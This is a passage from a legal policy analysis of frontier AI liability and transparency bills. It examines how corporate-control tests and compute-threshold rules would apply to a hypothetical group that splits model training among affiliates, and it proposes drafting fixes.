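- **One decisive intervention.** If Holdings' safety chief cancels Training One's tests once, that might make Holdings directly liable by analogy with *Bestfoods*. It might not satisfy the ARCH Act, so on this point the bill could be narrower than the Superfund rule.
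- **Executives with two jobs.** Elon Musk led both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI. If he decided when to release a model, victims would argue that SpaceX was managing the release through him, and SpaceX would reply that he was acting as the head of xAI. The bill has no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

The test also affects sister companies. Services is under common control with Training One, but that control counts only if it is exercised through managerial authority. If Holdings does not manage either company, neither Holdings nor Services is a developer under this clause. Services might still qualify if its own staff decide when and how Training One's model goes on sale, because release is one of the four listed activities.

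The bill holds a developer liable only if it belongs to the chain of development, which requires "acts or omissions" that contributed to the model's capabilities or to the way it was deployed. This protects a sister company that had nothing to do with the model. The word "omissions" helps victims, since a parent that ran Training One's safety work and failed to order an obvious test would probably be in the chain.

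Section 6(b) seems to aim at affiliated resellers and suppliers but may add nothing. Section 6 exempts deployers, resellers, cloud providers and several other groups. Section 6(b) then withdraws those exemptions from any "parent, subsidiary, or affiliate" of a developer "under common control through day-to-day managerial authority". The phrase about managerial authority could apply to all three nouns or only to "affiliate":

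- If it applies to all three, a company that fails the condition is already a developer under the bill's definition, so section 6(b) changes nothing.
- If it applies only to "affiliate", Holdings fails the condition simply by being the parent. But section 5 imposes liability only on developers, and the first sentence of section 6 protects everyone else. Holdings would lose an exemption it did not need.

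The heading of section 6 refers to "unaffiliated downstream parties", so the drafters probably wanted affiliated ones to be liable. They could achieve this by adding that anyone who fails the independence conditions is liable as a developer.

The Future of Life Institute also has a product liability bill, which uses the same management test but joins the two parts of the main definition with "or" where the ARCH Act uses "and". A company that only "maintains, or controls" a frontier model is therefore a developer, even if it never trained one. That would probably include Services, and it would include Holdings if Holdings owned the weights. This change does more to reach the rest of the Alder group than the affiliate clause does, but victims suing under this bill would have to prove that the model was defective.

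The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, treats resellers differently. It would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is "available and solvent", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. A company like Services would therefore stay in the case if the developer had collapsed, and no one would have to prove who controls whom. But Training One would still be solvent on the day the victims sued, because it would have $500 million and no judgment against it. The condition would work better if it required the developer to be able to pay the damages claimed.

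### Staying out of management

The main objection to the ARCH Act's test is that it penalizes a parent for supervising safety. "Evaluation" is one of the four activities that can make an affiliate a developer, so Holdings becomes one if it takes charge of safety and pays for the testing. On the earlier figures, this safety work halves the chance of an accident but leaves the group $150 million worse off than if Holdings had left Training One alone.

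*Bestfoods* creates a similar incentive, but the Supreme Court had to interpret an existing law, while the ARCH Act's drafters could choose their own test.

The exemption for passive investors and lenders is meant to protect frontier laboratories' access to outside money, which they need in enormous amounts. A pension fund with 2% of a developer has no influence over its training runs, and a bank that lends money for a data center may know nothing about AI. If either could owe billions of dollars after an accident, it would demand a much higher return or refuse to provide the money. Both need to know in advance what they can do without becoming liable, and "do not manage the AI work" is a boundary they can understand.

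Superfund's history supports this argument. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could owe cleanup costs if its involvement in a borrower's finances showed that it could influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste. Banks protested that they would have to stop lending to whole industries. In 1996, Congress amended the law to protect lenders unless they actually took part in management, and specified that having an unused right to control the borrower did not count as taking part.

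But Congress was protecting lenders, whose profit is limited to interest. That reasoning does not extend easily to a parent that owns all of a subsidiary, appoints its board and receives all of its profits. Holdings doesn't need the protection a bank needs, because it can replace Training One's managers if it dislikes the risks they take.

The 1996 amendment also partly addresses the safety problem by listing things a lender may do without counting as taking part in management, such as inspecting the property and requiring the borrower to clean up a spill. An AI bill could similarly let minority investors and lenders audit a developer, pay for tests or insist on a delay for safety reasons without counting as developers themselves. Majority owners would be liable whether or not they managed the work, so they would gain nothing by avoiding oversight.

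In practice, the ARCH Act's test would still cover many parent companies. A training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the release date of a major model affects the whole group's revenue, so few parents would leave decisions about either entirely to a subsidiary. The parents most likely to do so are those trying to avoid the definition, which are the companies an anti-evasion clause is meant to reach.

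### Ownership, votes and power

If management is the wrong test for majority owners, a bill needs another definition of control. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the law requires it to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer. In the AGORA copy, these criteria apply to "frontier developer" and similar terms, but they suit a definition of control equally well.

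A day-to-day management test is a poor way to decide whether a parent company counts as the developer. The parent cannot be sure in advance how a court will describe its conduct, the facts are complicated, and the evidence is inside the company.

An ownership test is much easier to apply, because anyone with the share register can check whether Holdings owns more than half of Training One. But a company's majority owner may not control it. A founder may own 15% of the company and have most of the votes, and an investor may own 60% in shares that carry no votes.

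Voting power is closer to what matters, because whoever chooses the directors can usually decide how much the company spends on safety. But a test that counts only shareholders' votes can miss rights that a contract or charter gives to someone else. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for example, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to choose a majority of the directors.

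A test based on the power to control covers all of these arrangements, but it also leads to more disputes. None of the three state laws defines "control", but their definition of an affiliate closely follows a federal securities rule. That rule defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. A court would probably use this definition. Holdings would then control Training One even if it never used that power.

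Banking law combines fixed tests of control with a discretionary one. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose a majority of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company with a smaller stake has a "controlling influence", although the law presumes that a company with under 5% of the votes does not. Most companies can therefore tell from a document whether they control a bank, and the regulator can still deal with unusual arrangements.

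A 25% threshold is probably too low for AI liability, since it would make many minority investors responsible for harms they could not have prevented. A better rule might add board control to the majority-ownership test from the last section, covering anyone who owns more than half of a developer or can choose most of its directors. The vaguer tests would then matter only for arrangements designed to avoid those two.

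### Testing the definitions on real companies

OpenAI's ownership shows how much the choice of test can matter. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company that develops OpenAI's models, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Later share sales have probably reduced both percentages.

Microsoft sells cloud services to OpenAI and owns a large minority stake in it. It doesn't choose OpenAI's board, so it would not be liable under the rule suggested above. The ARCH Act exempts companies that supply computing as long as they do not "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, evaluation or release. Selling cloud services would not lose Microsoft this exemption, but the two companies have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before release. Victims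 could cite that board as evidence that Microsoft helped to shape releases. The review was presumably good for safety, but a cautious lawyer might advise a company in Microsoft's position to withdraw from it.

The OpenAI Foundation is in the opposite position: it holds a minority of OpenAI's shares but can appoint and remove its directors. A test based on who chooses the board would cover the foundation, but an ownership test would not. It is unclear whether the ARCH Act would cover it, because the foundation's safety committee can stop a release, but that authority may not count as day-to-day.

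But making the foundation liable might not produce much money for victims. Most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and those shares could lose much of their value after a catastrophe that OpenAI caused. The same would be true of any parent whose main asset is the developer, so a definition of control that correctly identifies who was responsible for the risk may still lead to a defendant without independent assets.

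Suppose Holdings and an unrelated company form a joint venture in which each owns half of a developer and appoints half of its directors. A test that requires more than 50% would cover neither company, although together they control everything the developer does. A threshold of "50% or more" would cover both. With three equal owners, a bill would need to add the stakes of companies that have agreed to run the developer together. The ARCH Act would reach whichever owner actually ran the training, which is sensible if one of them did, but it might reach nobody if the owners hired independent managers.

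(Stargate, the data-center venture that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced in January 2025, is an easier case. Its purpose is to build computing infrastructure, so it would probably fall under the ARCH Act's exemption unless it began to influence the models themselves.)

Chip-financing vehicles matter more for who owns the assets than for who is responsible. Press reports in October 2025 described a plan in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. Such a company has no say over training. If outside investors own it, it should not be liable, and no definition of control would make it so.

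The result is different if the developer's own parent owns the vehicle. Suppose Holdings creates Alder Chips, which owns $8 billion of processors and rents them to Training One. The ARCH Act exempts Alder Chips unless it takes part in managing the AI work, so victims could not reach the group's most valuable equipment. Making Holdings liable as the majority owner would largely solve this, because its assets include its shares in Alder Chips. Victims could collect whatever those shares were worth after Alder Chips had paid its lenders.

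Google is involved in the Character.AI litigation although it is not the parent of the company that runs the service, which lets users talk to fictional characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company. In August 2024, Google rehired both and licensed the company's technology without buying the company, in a deal that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion.

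Two months later, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily. Google answered that the two businesses were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case against Google continue. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed to the underlying model, which could make it responsible as a component manufacturer, and that it knowingly assisted the company's wrongdoing. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either claim was right.

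None of the definitions of control would clearly have covered Google. It did not own a majority of the company, and the public record doesn't show that it chose the board or ran the business day to day. The ARCH Act would not have applied anyway because it covers only catastrophic harm. Garcia could still bring ordinary tort claims against Google because they concerned what it had allegedly contributed, not whether it controlled the company. A liability bill should therefore preserve such claims, as the ARCH Act does, and not treat its definition of developer as a complete list of who can be responsible.

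| Arrangement | Owns more than half | Can choose most of the board | Meets the ARCH Act's management test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Holdings, leaving Training One alone | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Each owner of an equal joint venture | No | No | Only if it runs the AI work |
| Outside company that rents out chips | No | No | No |
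| Google and Character.AI | No | No evidence that it could | Probably not |

### New York's ownership disclosure

Victims can apply these tests only if they can find out who owns the developer. New York's amended RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer or did in the previous five years. If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only those with 50% or more.

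The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. Illinois copied the requirement but made renewal annual. SB 53 has no equivalent, as Morrison Foerster points out.

The list of former owners could be especially useful against evasion, because Holdings would still appear on it even if it had sold its stake in Training One a year before the accident. But the law is unclear when a closely held company has a publicly traded parent, which is a common structure. If Holdings is listed on a stock exchange, Training One fits both descriptions, and the New York State Senate text does not specify which list it must provide.

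The duty is also limited to ownership, so a developer does not have to disclose who can appoint its directors, what assets it has, how much insurance it has or whether its parent has guaranteed its debts. The state will publish the names of developers that have filed, but the law doesn't clearly give victims access to the ownership lists. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Before fees, that comes to $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

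New York might be able to fix some of this without a new law. The statement must include any information the responsible office requires, and the office has broad power to make rules. The office could ask for voting agreements, rights to appoint directors and a recent balance sheet.

### Definitions in an immunity bill

When a bill protects developers from liability, all of these definitions determine who is protected rather than who is liable. The clearest example is Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. As introduced, it would free a developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. OpenAI backed the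 bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

SB 3444 defines a developer as "a person or organization" that trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and doesn't mention affiliates. If Training One meets the bill's conditions, it isn't liable. The bill doesn't protect Services, which only sells the model, so victims could still sue it for negligence.

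Holdings would now have a reason to claim that it was deeply involved. Under the ARCH Act it would insist that Training One had made all the decisions, but under SB 3444 it could argue that it "initiated the training" by approving and paying for the project. It might also argue that the entire Alder group is one "organization". If those arguments failed, victims could still sue Holdings for its own carelessness. But they could not pierce the corporate veil to collect Training One's debt from Holdings, since Training One would be immune and owe them nothing.

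Adding a broad definition of "affiliate" to this bill would help the group rather than the victims. If the immunity extended to every company under common control, the documents Training One published could protect all of Alder. Holdings might then owe nothing even if its safety chief had carelessly canceled the test that would have prevented the accident.

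## What counts as one training run

A rule that makes parent companies pay has no effect unless some company in the group is a covered developer. The last two sections assumed one was, by having Training One do all of Alder's training. In the original example, Training One performed 7×10^25 operations and handed the weights to Training Two, which performed another 6×10^25. Each stage is below the 10^26 threshold, so whether any company is covered depends on which operations the statute counts together.

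A threshold could apply to any of four units:

- a run, meaning one session of training from start to finish
- a model, meaning all the training that went into one set of weights
- a project, meaning all the work under one plan, even if it produces several models
- a developer's total, meaning everything that one company trains in a given period

The choice changes who is covered. Suppose an unrelated company trains three separate models with 4×10^25 operations each. No single run or model passes 10^26, but the developer's total is 1.2×10^26. Alder's case is the reverse, because its model exceeds the threshold but neither company's total does.

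The model is the most sensible unit for a law about catastrophic harm, because more training tends to make a model more capable, and three modest models are not equivalent to one large one. But the statute also has to identify a developer, and several of the texts do that based on what each company did itself.

### The ARCH Act's "training run"

The Future of Life Institute's bill applies its compute threshold to a "training run", a term it doesn't define. It covers a person that "conducted or directed a training run using aggregate computational resources" above 10^26. "Aggregate" describes the resources, so it most naturally means the total across all the processors or data centers working on a single run. It doesn't clearly require adding separate runs together.

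Victims could argue that Alder's two stages are one run. A developer that pauses for a weekend to repair its machines has not started a new run, and the calculations are the same if another company restarts the machines. Alder would reply that the bill treats later training as a separate contribution, because its chain of development lists the base model's developer and then any developer that carried out further "capability enhancement". The victims have the better argument if Training Two simply continued with the same kind of data and the same settings, but Alder's case is stronger if Training Two used its 6×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning.

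Even if the stages count as one run, a company must have "conducted" or "directed" it. Training Two performed only 46% of the operations. Holdings, the parent, is the better target because, if it planned both stages, it arguably directed all 1.3×10^26 operations. It must also develop, maintain or control the model, which it does if it owns the weights.

If the stages count as two runs, the group has no covered developer. The bill's control test covers anyone who controls, or is controlled by, "such a person", meaning someone who already meets the main definition. No one in the group does, so the test doesn't apply, and Holdings avoids liability even if its staff manage both companies every day. Joint liability doesn't change this, because the chain of development contains only frontier developers.

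The same limit can produce an odd result when nobody has split anything. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.1×10^26 operations, and an unrelated company then uses 2×10^25 to make it much better at attacking power grids. Only the original developer can owe damages under the bill, although the other company did the more dangerous work. (Victims could still sue that company for negligence.)

A drafter could fix the Alder problem by replacing "a training run" with "one or more training runs that contributed to the same model". The bill would then need a rule on whose runs to add together.

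### SB 1047's missing developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It did not specify who had to do the training, so Alder's finished model would have been covered.

Its developer is harder to find. The bill defined a developer as a person that performs the initial training of a covered model, and it gave two ways to do this:

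1. Train a model with enough computation to pass the main threshold. Neither company did.
2. Fine-tune an existing covered model with more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Training Two used twice that amount, but the model it received had only 7×10^25 operations behind it and was not yet covered.

If a court considered each company separately, it would find a covered model with no developer, and the bill's safety duties applied only to developers. The bill's definition of "person" solved this by including any "group of persons acting in concert". If Training One and Training Two followed a common plan, they would together count as one person that performed all 1.3×10^26 operations. The state would have to prove the plan, but the transfer of weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be evidence of it.

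The fine-tuning threshold had a separate gap. The bill also regulated "derivatives" of covered models, but a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations counted as one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $9 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

The bill also did not specify whether successive rounds of fine-tuning should be added together. An earlier example assumed that Alder's computing cost $300 million, or about $23 million for each 10^25 operations. At that price, a group that wanted to apply 6×10^25 operations of fine-tuning to a covered model could divide the work into 14 rounds of just under $10 million each and argue that no round counted.

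Rhode Island's H 5224 and New York's A8833 use the same two conditions, so plaintiffs could face a similar argument about whose training counts. H 8052, the later Rhode Island bill, has no threshold, so that argument doesn't arise.

### SB 53 and its successors

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) expressly counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

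The rule clearly adds the stages together when one company does everything, but its wording is less clear when there are two. It does not specify who must have carried out the "original training run", and the "preceding foundation model" could be another company's. On this broader reading, Training Two is the developer, its 6×10^25 is a modification, and Training One's 7×10^25 is the original run. Alder would argue that "the developer" means the same company throughout, so the rule counts only that company's own work. The broader reading seems better because the main definition depends on how much computation went into the model, regardless of who supplied it.

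But the state would then also have to show that Training Two is a frontier developer, which means a person who trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. Training Two has used 6×10^25, which is below the threshold. The state could argue that Training Two also used the earlier computation by building on it, but that would be a strained reading of "used".

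The text better supports a claim against Holdings. If Holdings launched the project with a plan for 1.3×10^26 operations, it arguably initiated the training and intended to use that amount through its subsidiaries. The argument is much weaker if Holdings decided on the second stage only after seeing the results of the first.

SB 1047's definition of "person", which included a group "acting in concert", would have helped here, but SB 53's definitions omit it. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which has been enacted, both copy California's rule on computation and restore the "acting in concert" language.

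Illinois also changed its definition of a frontier developer. The version that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and it drops the words about what the person has used or intends to use. Training Two trained a model whose total computing power meets the specifications, so Illinois would have the easiest case of the three states.

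Latham & Watkins describes the threshold definitions in the three laws as "materially identical". That is right for a company that trains its own model from start to finish, but in a case like Alder's the small differences could decide the outcome. Law firms' summaries tend to omit the words that cause the difficulty. Davis Polk (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* both describe the count as including later training "applied to a preceding foundation model", without specifying who applies it. These are short client notes, not considered opinions on split training, so they are weak evidence of how a court would rule.

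According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), businesses that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. That doesn't settle whether a business that further trains another company's model is one.

The FRONTIER Act repeats California's rule but may not cover Training Two's work at all. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed. If Training Two continued the original training on more text before anyone had deployed the model, its work might fit none of these categories. The Commerce Department would have to issue regulations on what counts as a substantial modification, and these could partly close the gap. The bill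 also refers to an "entity" instead of a "person" and doesn't define the term to include groups.

These questions became more important as SB 53 moved through the legislature. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators responded to opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, the first of which are due by January 1, 2027.

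### Developer totals and the EU's cumulative count

Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses a developer's total across models, measured in dollars instead of operations. A large developer is a person that has developed at least one foundation model with $5 million of computing power and, in the previous 12 months, one or more models with a combined total of at least $100 million. Before its 2026 rewrite, the RAISE Act also used dollar amounts, both to define covered developers (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026) and in a $100 million cost test for frontier models (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

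At $300 million for the whole model, Training One's share is about $162 million and Training Two's is about $138 million. If each company did its work within the 12 months, Michigan's bill would cover both without joining anything. But it has no wording on affiliates or groups, so Holdings could use four companies that spend $75 million each. One company could also spread the work evenly over four years, at $75 million a year. (The bill requires safety protocols and audits and would not compensate victims. It went to the House Judiciary Committee in June 2025.)

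The European Union's AI Act counts the total computation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring additional safety duties, when this "cumulative" amount exceeds 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the usual American threshold, so each of Alder's stages exceeds it alone. The group would need at least 13 stages to keep each one within the limit, and a cumulative count would still add them together.

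The Act places these duties on the model's provider, meaning a person that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The phrase "has one developed" helps against splitting, because a company that orders the training and sells the result can't avoid the Act by having others do the work. Like the American transparency laws, the Act relies on public enforcement and does not make providers compensate victims.

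Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training Two's 6×10^25 operations are 86% of Training One's 7×10^25, so Training Two would qualify as a provider even if the companies had no connection.

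A proportional threshold adjusts as models grow, but it can miss gradual change. If three unrelated companies in turn each add 30% to the computation of the model they receive, the total more than doubles, yet none of them passes the one-third mark. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself.

The table applies each text to Alder's two stages. It assumes that both took place within a year.

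| Text | Unit | Does the model or run pass the threshold? | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Run | Only if the two stages are one run | Holdings, if it directed both stages; otherwise probably nobody |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Model | Yes | Both training companies if they acted in concert; otherwise nobody |
| SB 53 | Model | Probably | Uncertain; Holdings if it planned both stages from the start |
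| RAISE Act | Model | Probably | The companies as a group, if they acted in concert |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Model | Probably | Training Two, or the companies as a group |
| FRONTIER Act | Model | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| HB 4668 (Michigan) | Developer's total | Each company passes $100 million | Both training companies |
| EU AI Act | Model | Yes, each stage passes 10^25 | Whoever markets the model under its own name |

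### How other laws join divided acts

Legislators and regulators have dealt with this problem wherever a law depends on size. Four American examples use noticeably different tests.

A company that sells shares or bonds must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions only cover offerings up to a certain size, so a company could divide a large offering into several small ones to avoid registering. For decades, the Commission decided whether to combine, or "integrate", offerings by asking five questions: whether they were part of one financing plan, whether they involved the same kind of security, whether they took place at about the same time, whether they brought in the same kind of payment, and whether they served the same general purpose.

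Rule 152, which the Commission rewrote in 2020, is simpler. The seller must show that each offering would be lawful by itself, and offerings more than 30 days apart are generally safe. The rule does not protect any plan or scheme to evade registration. A 30-day gap would work poorly for AI, because Training Two could store the weights for 31 days and then resume training. The old question of whether the offerings belong to a single plan fits training much better.

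Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add together same-day transactions that they know are by or for the same person. Splitting a transaction to evade the report is also a crime, even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to evade the report. Banking law thus combines an automatic rule for the obvious cases with a purpose test for people who spread transactions across several banks or days.

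Companies planning large mergers must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before closing. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, the agencies disregard any transaction or device meant to avoid this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The Justice Department used the rule against Canon and Toshiba, alleging that in 2016 Canon paid about $6 billion for Toshiba's medical-equipment business while a newly created company held the voting shares for a nominal sum, which let Toshiba receive the money before the review. The companies paid $5 million in 2019 to settle.

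Unlike the pension statute in *Sun Capital*, this rule specifies what a court should do after it ignores the arrangement. Under an AI version, a court would treat Alder's two stages as the single run they were in substance. That version would have the same weakness as SB 1047's clause on corporate form, because Alder could point to a tax reason for using two companies.

Air-pollution law has a test for split projects that doesn't depend on the owner's motive. Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large plant may need a permit for a change that increases emissions by more than a set amount, such as 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. An owner could present one 60-ton expansion as two 30-ton projects. The Environmental Protection Agency's policy, confirmed in 2018, is to combine projects that are "substantially related", either technically or economically. The agency presumes that projects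 three or more years apart are not substantially related.

Alder's stages would easily meet that test, because Training Two could not have begun without Training One's weights. But any company's fine-tuning of a downloaded model would meet it too. Projects at one plant at least have the same owner, whereas a test based only on technical dependence would treat training by unrelated companies as a single run.

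### A clause for training

The best parts of these laws suggest a clause along the following lines:

1. Count all the training that contributed to the same weights, in however many stages, if the companies that carried it out are under common control or agreed on a later stage before it began.
2. Treat each of those companies as a developer of the finished model. A licence offered to the public on equal terms is not an agreement for this purpose.
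3. If a company has no such connection with the earlier developers, count their training toward its total only if its own stages together use at least 3×10^25 operations.
4. Do not count a stranger's later training against the company that released the weights.
5. If anyone divides training in order to stay below the threshold, ignore the division and apply the law to the training as a whole.

In Alder's case, the first rule adds the two stages together and the second makes both training companies developers, whatever the group's motives were. Victims can still collect only $1 billion. But because the group now contains covered subsidiaries, a clause that makes majority owners liable can apply to Holdings.

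A rule that counts all the computation used to train a model can also catch a company that isn't trying to evade the law. Suppose a small firm called Birch downloads a model whose weights anyone may use, which an unrelated developer trained with 9.9×10^25 operations. Birch spends under $5 million on another 2×10^24 operations to improve the model's medical knowledge, bringing the total to 1.01×10^26. If the law applied its threshold to the finished model's total, Birch would count as having trained a frontier model, and under a strict-liability bill it could owe the full $10 billion after contributing 2% of the training.

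The clause does not cover Birch, which has no agreement with the original developer beyond the public licence and whose own work is far below 3×10^25. The original developer isn't covered either, because its 9.9×10^25 was under the threshold and an unrelated party's work doesn't count toward its total. As a result, a model slightly over 10^26 has no covered developer. This seems acceptable, since the model is barely different from one that the law already doesn't cover.

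Leaving Birch uncovered would be less acceptable if it started from an open model with 7×10^25 operations and added 6×10^25. The result would be as large as Alder's model and perhaps as dangerous, so the third rule covers Birch in this case. The 3×10^25 figure comes from SB 1047, but the clause drops SB 1047's condition that the starting model already be covered. A company that can spend about $138 million on a stage of training can reasonably be expected to consider its legal position first.

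To do that, Birch has to know how much computation went into the model it downloaded. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report, which covers such things as languages and intended uses but not training computation. A developer below the threshold need not publish one. A bill with this clause should require anyone who releases or transfers the weights of a large model to state the running total of training computation. A later developer could then rely on that figure unless it had reason to doubt it.

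The second rule may be too harsh on contractors. If Holdings hired an outside firm to run 1% of the training, that firm would become jointly liable for the entire loss. A drafter could borrow the European idea of a person that "has" a model developed, attribute the contractor's operations to its client, and make the contractor a developer only if its own share was substantial. The exception should not apply to affiliates, or each Alder company would call itself the other's contractor.

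The clause would miss distillation, because it follows weights. Holdings could also arrange for five friendly companies, with no common owner and no written agreement, to add 1.2×10^25 operations each. Since each company's share is below the 3×10^25 threshold, the state or the victims would have to prove that the companies were working together.

### What compute providers' records could show

Few companies can perform 10^25 operations without renting or owning many specialized chips, and whoever operates those chips has records of who used them. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to keep some of these records. Section 22604 of the bill would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would pass 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

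When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and contact details
- record the source of payment, including account numbers
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request

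Such records could help connect the five friendly companies. They might show that one bank account paid for all five, or that the same engineers logged in to each company's machines from the same office. They might also show that each company's work began a few hours after the previous company's ended. None of these facts proves an agreement by itself, because companies often use the same contractors, but together they would be difficult to explain without one.

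Splitting the training might also have meant that the records were never created. The duty applied only when a customer used resources "sufficient to train a covered model". Training One's 7×10^25 operations were too few to train a covered model from scratch, but they would have been enough to create one by fine-tuning an existing covered model, so the state could argue that the duty applied. At 1.2×10^25 operations each, the five companies would have been below both thresholds.

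The section also did not require operators to record how many operations a customer performed or whether the work started from existing weights. Billing records would help an investigator estimate the number of operations, but an investigator trying to establish that five jobs trained one model would most want to know whether each job started from existing weights. If the companies rented from five different clouds, each operator would see only one job.

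A better rule would apply once a customer and its affiliates had together used around 10^25 operations in a year. The customer would have to name its ultimate parent and say whether it was continuing training from earlier weights and, if so, where they came from. A false answer would be useful evidence of a purpose to evade. The cloud operator would not have to inspect the model, so customers would have less reason to worry about their trade secrets, and the high threshold would spare ordinary cloud users.

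Penalties would also need attention. SB 1047 capped an operator's fine at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a maximum of $10 million for related violations. These fines are small compared with the revenue from a training run worth $100 million or more. The incentives are worse if the operator belongs to the developer's corporate group. In the earlier example, Alder Chips, the subsidiary that rents processors to Training One, would be keeping the evidence against its own parent. A bill could require such an operator to file its records with the state during training, before anyone is worried about a lawsuit.

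Neither SB 53 nor the ARCH Act has an equivalent of section 22604. Victims suing under the ARCH Act could demand a cloud company's records once their case was under way, but the bill would not require the company to have kept them.

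## Which computation should be added up

Rules that follow a model's weights miss distillation, which needs only the model's outputs. Suppose Training One trains a large model (the "teacher") with 2×10^26 operations, twice the usual threshold, and keeps it in-house. It then trains a smaller model (the "student") on the teacher's outputs with 10^25 operations, and Alder Services sells the student. At the earlier price of about $23 million per 10^25 operations, the teacher cost roughly $460 million and the student $23 million.

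The teacher model makes Training One a frontier developer under most of the bills, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. But if the student model causes the $10 billion accident, the victims generally have to show that the student is a frontier model too, and its own training used only a tenth of the threshold amount of computation.

A developer may distill a model without trying to evade the law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation notes that developers sometimes distill their flagship models into smaller, more efficient versions. A rule that added up computation only where the developer intended evasion would therefore miss many distilled models.

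### Adjusting the threshold for savings

One approach is to estimate how much computation a technique saves and lower the threshold to match. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) did this for four techniques in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They collected published measurements of the savings, checked whether Executive Order 14110, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 dealt with each technique, and then proposed a correction.

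Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate minor fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, from fine-tuning that amounts to retraining the model. They used the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how a language model's error falls as its training grows. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real. By the paper's formula, a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original computation, or 14.4% more. Pistillo and Villalobos round this up to 15% and would count fine-tuning only if it takes more than that share of the original computation.

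They would add successive rounds together, so a developer could not evade the threshold by splitting the work into small rounds, as SB 1047 might have allowed. Training Two's stage in the original example, at 86% of Training One's, would easily count. The rule would let a model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations receive another 14% and reach 1.13×10^26 without being treated as crossing the threshold, but that error seems tolerable. A more serious problem is that computation can be a poor guide to what fine-tuning achieves. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of its original computation.

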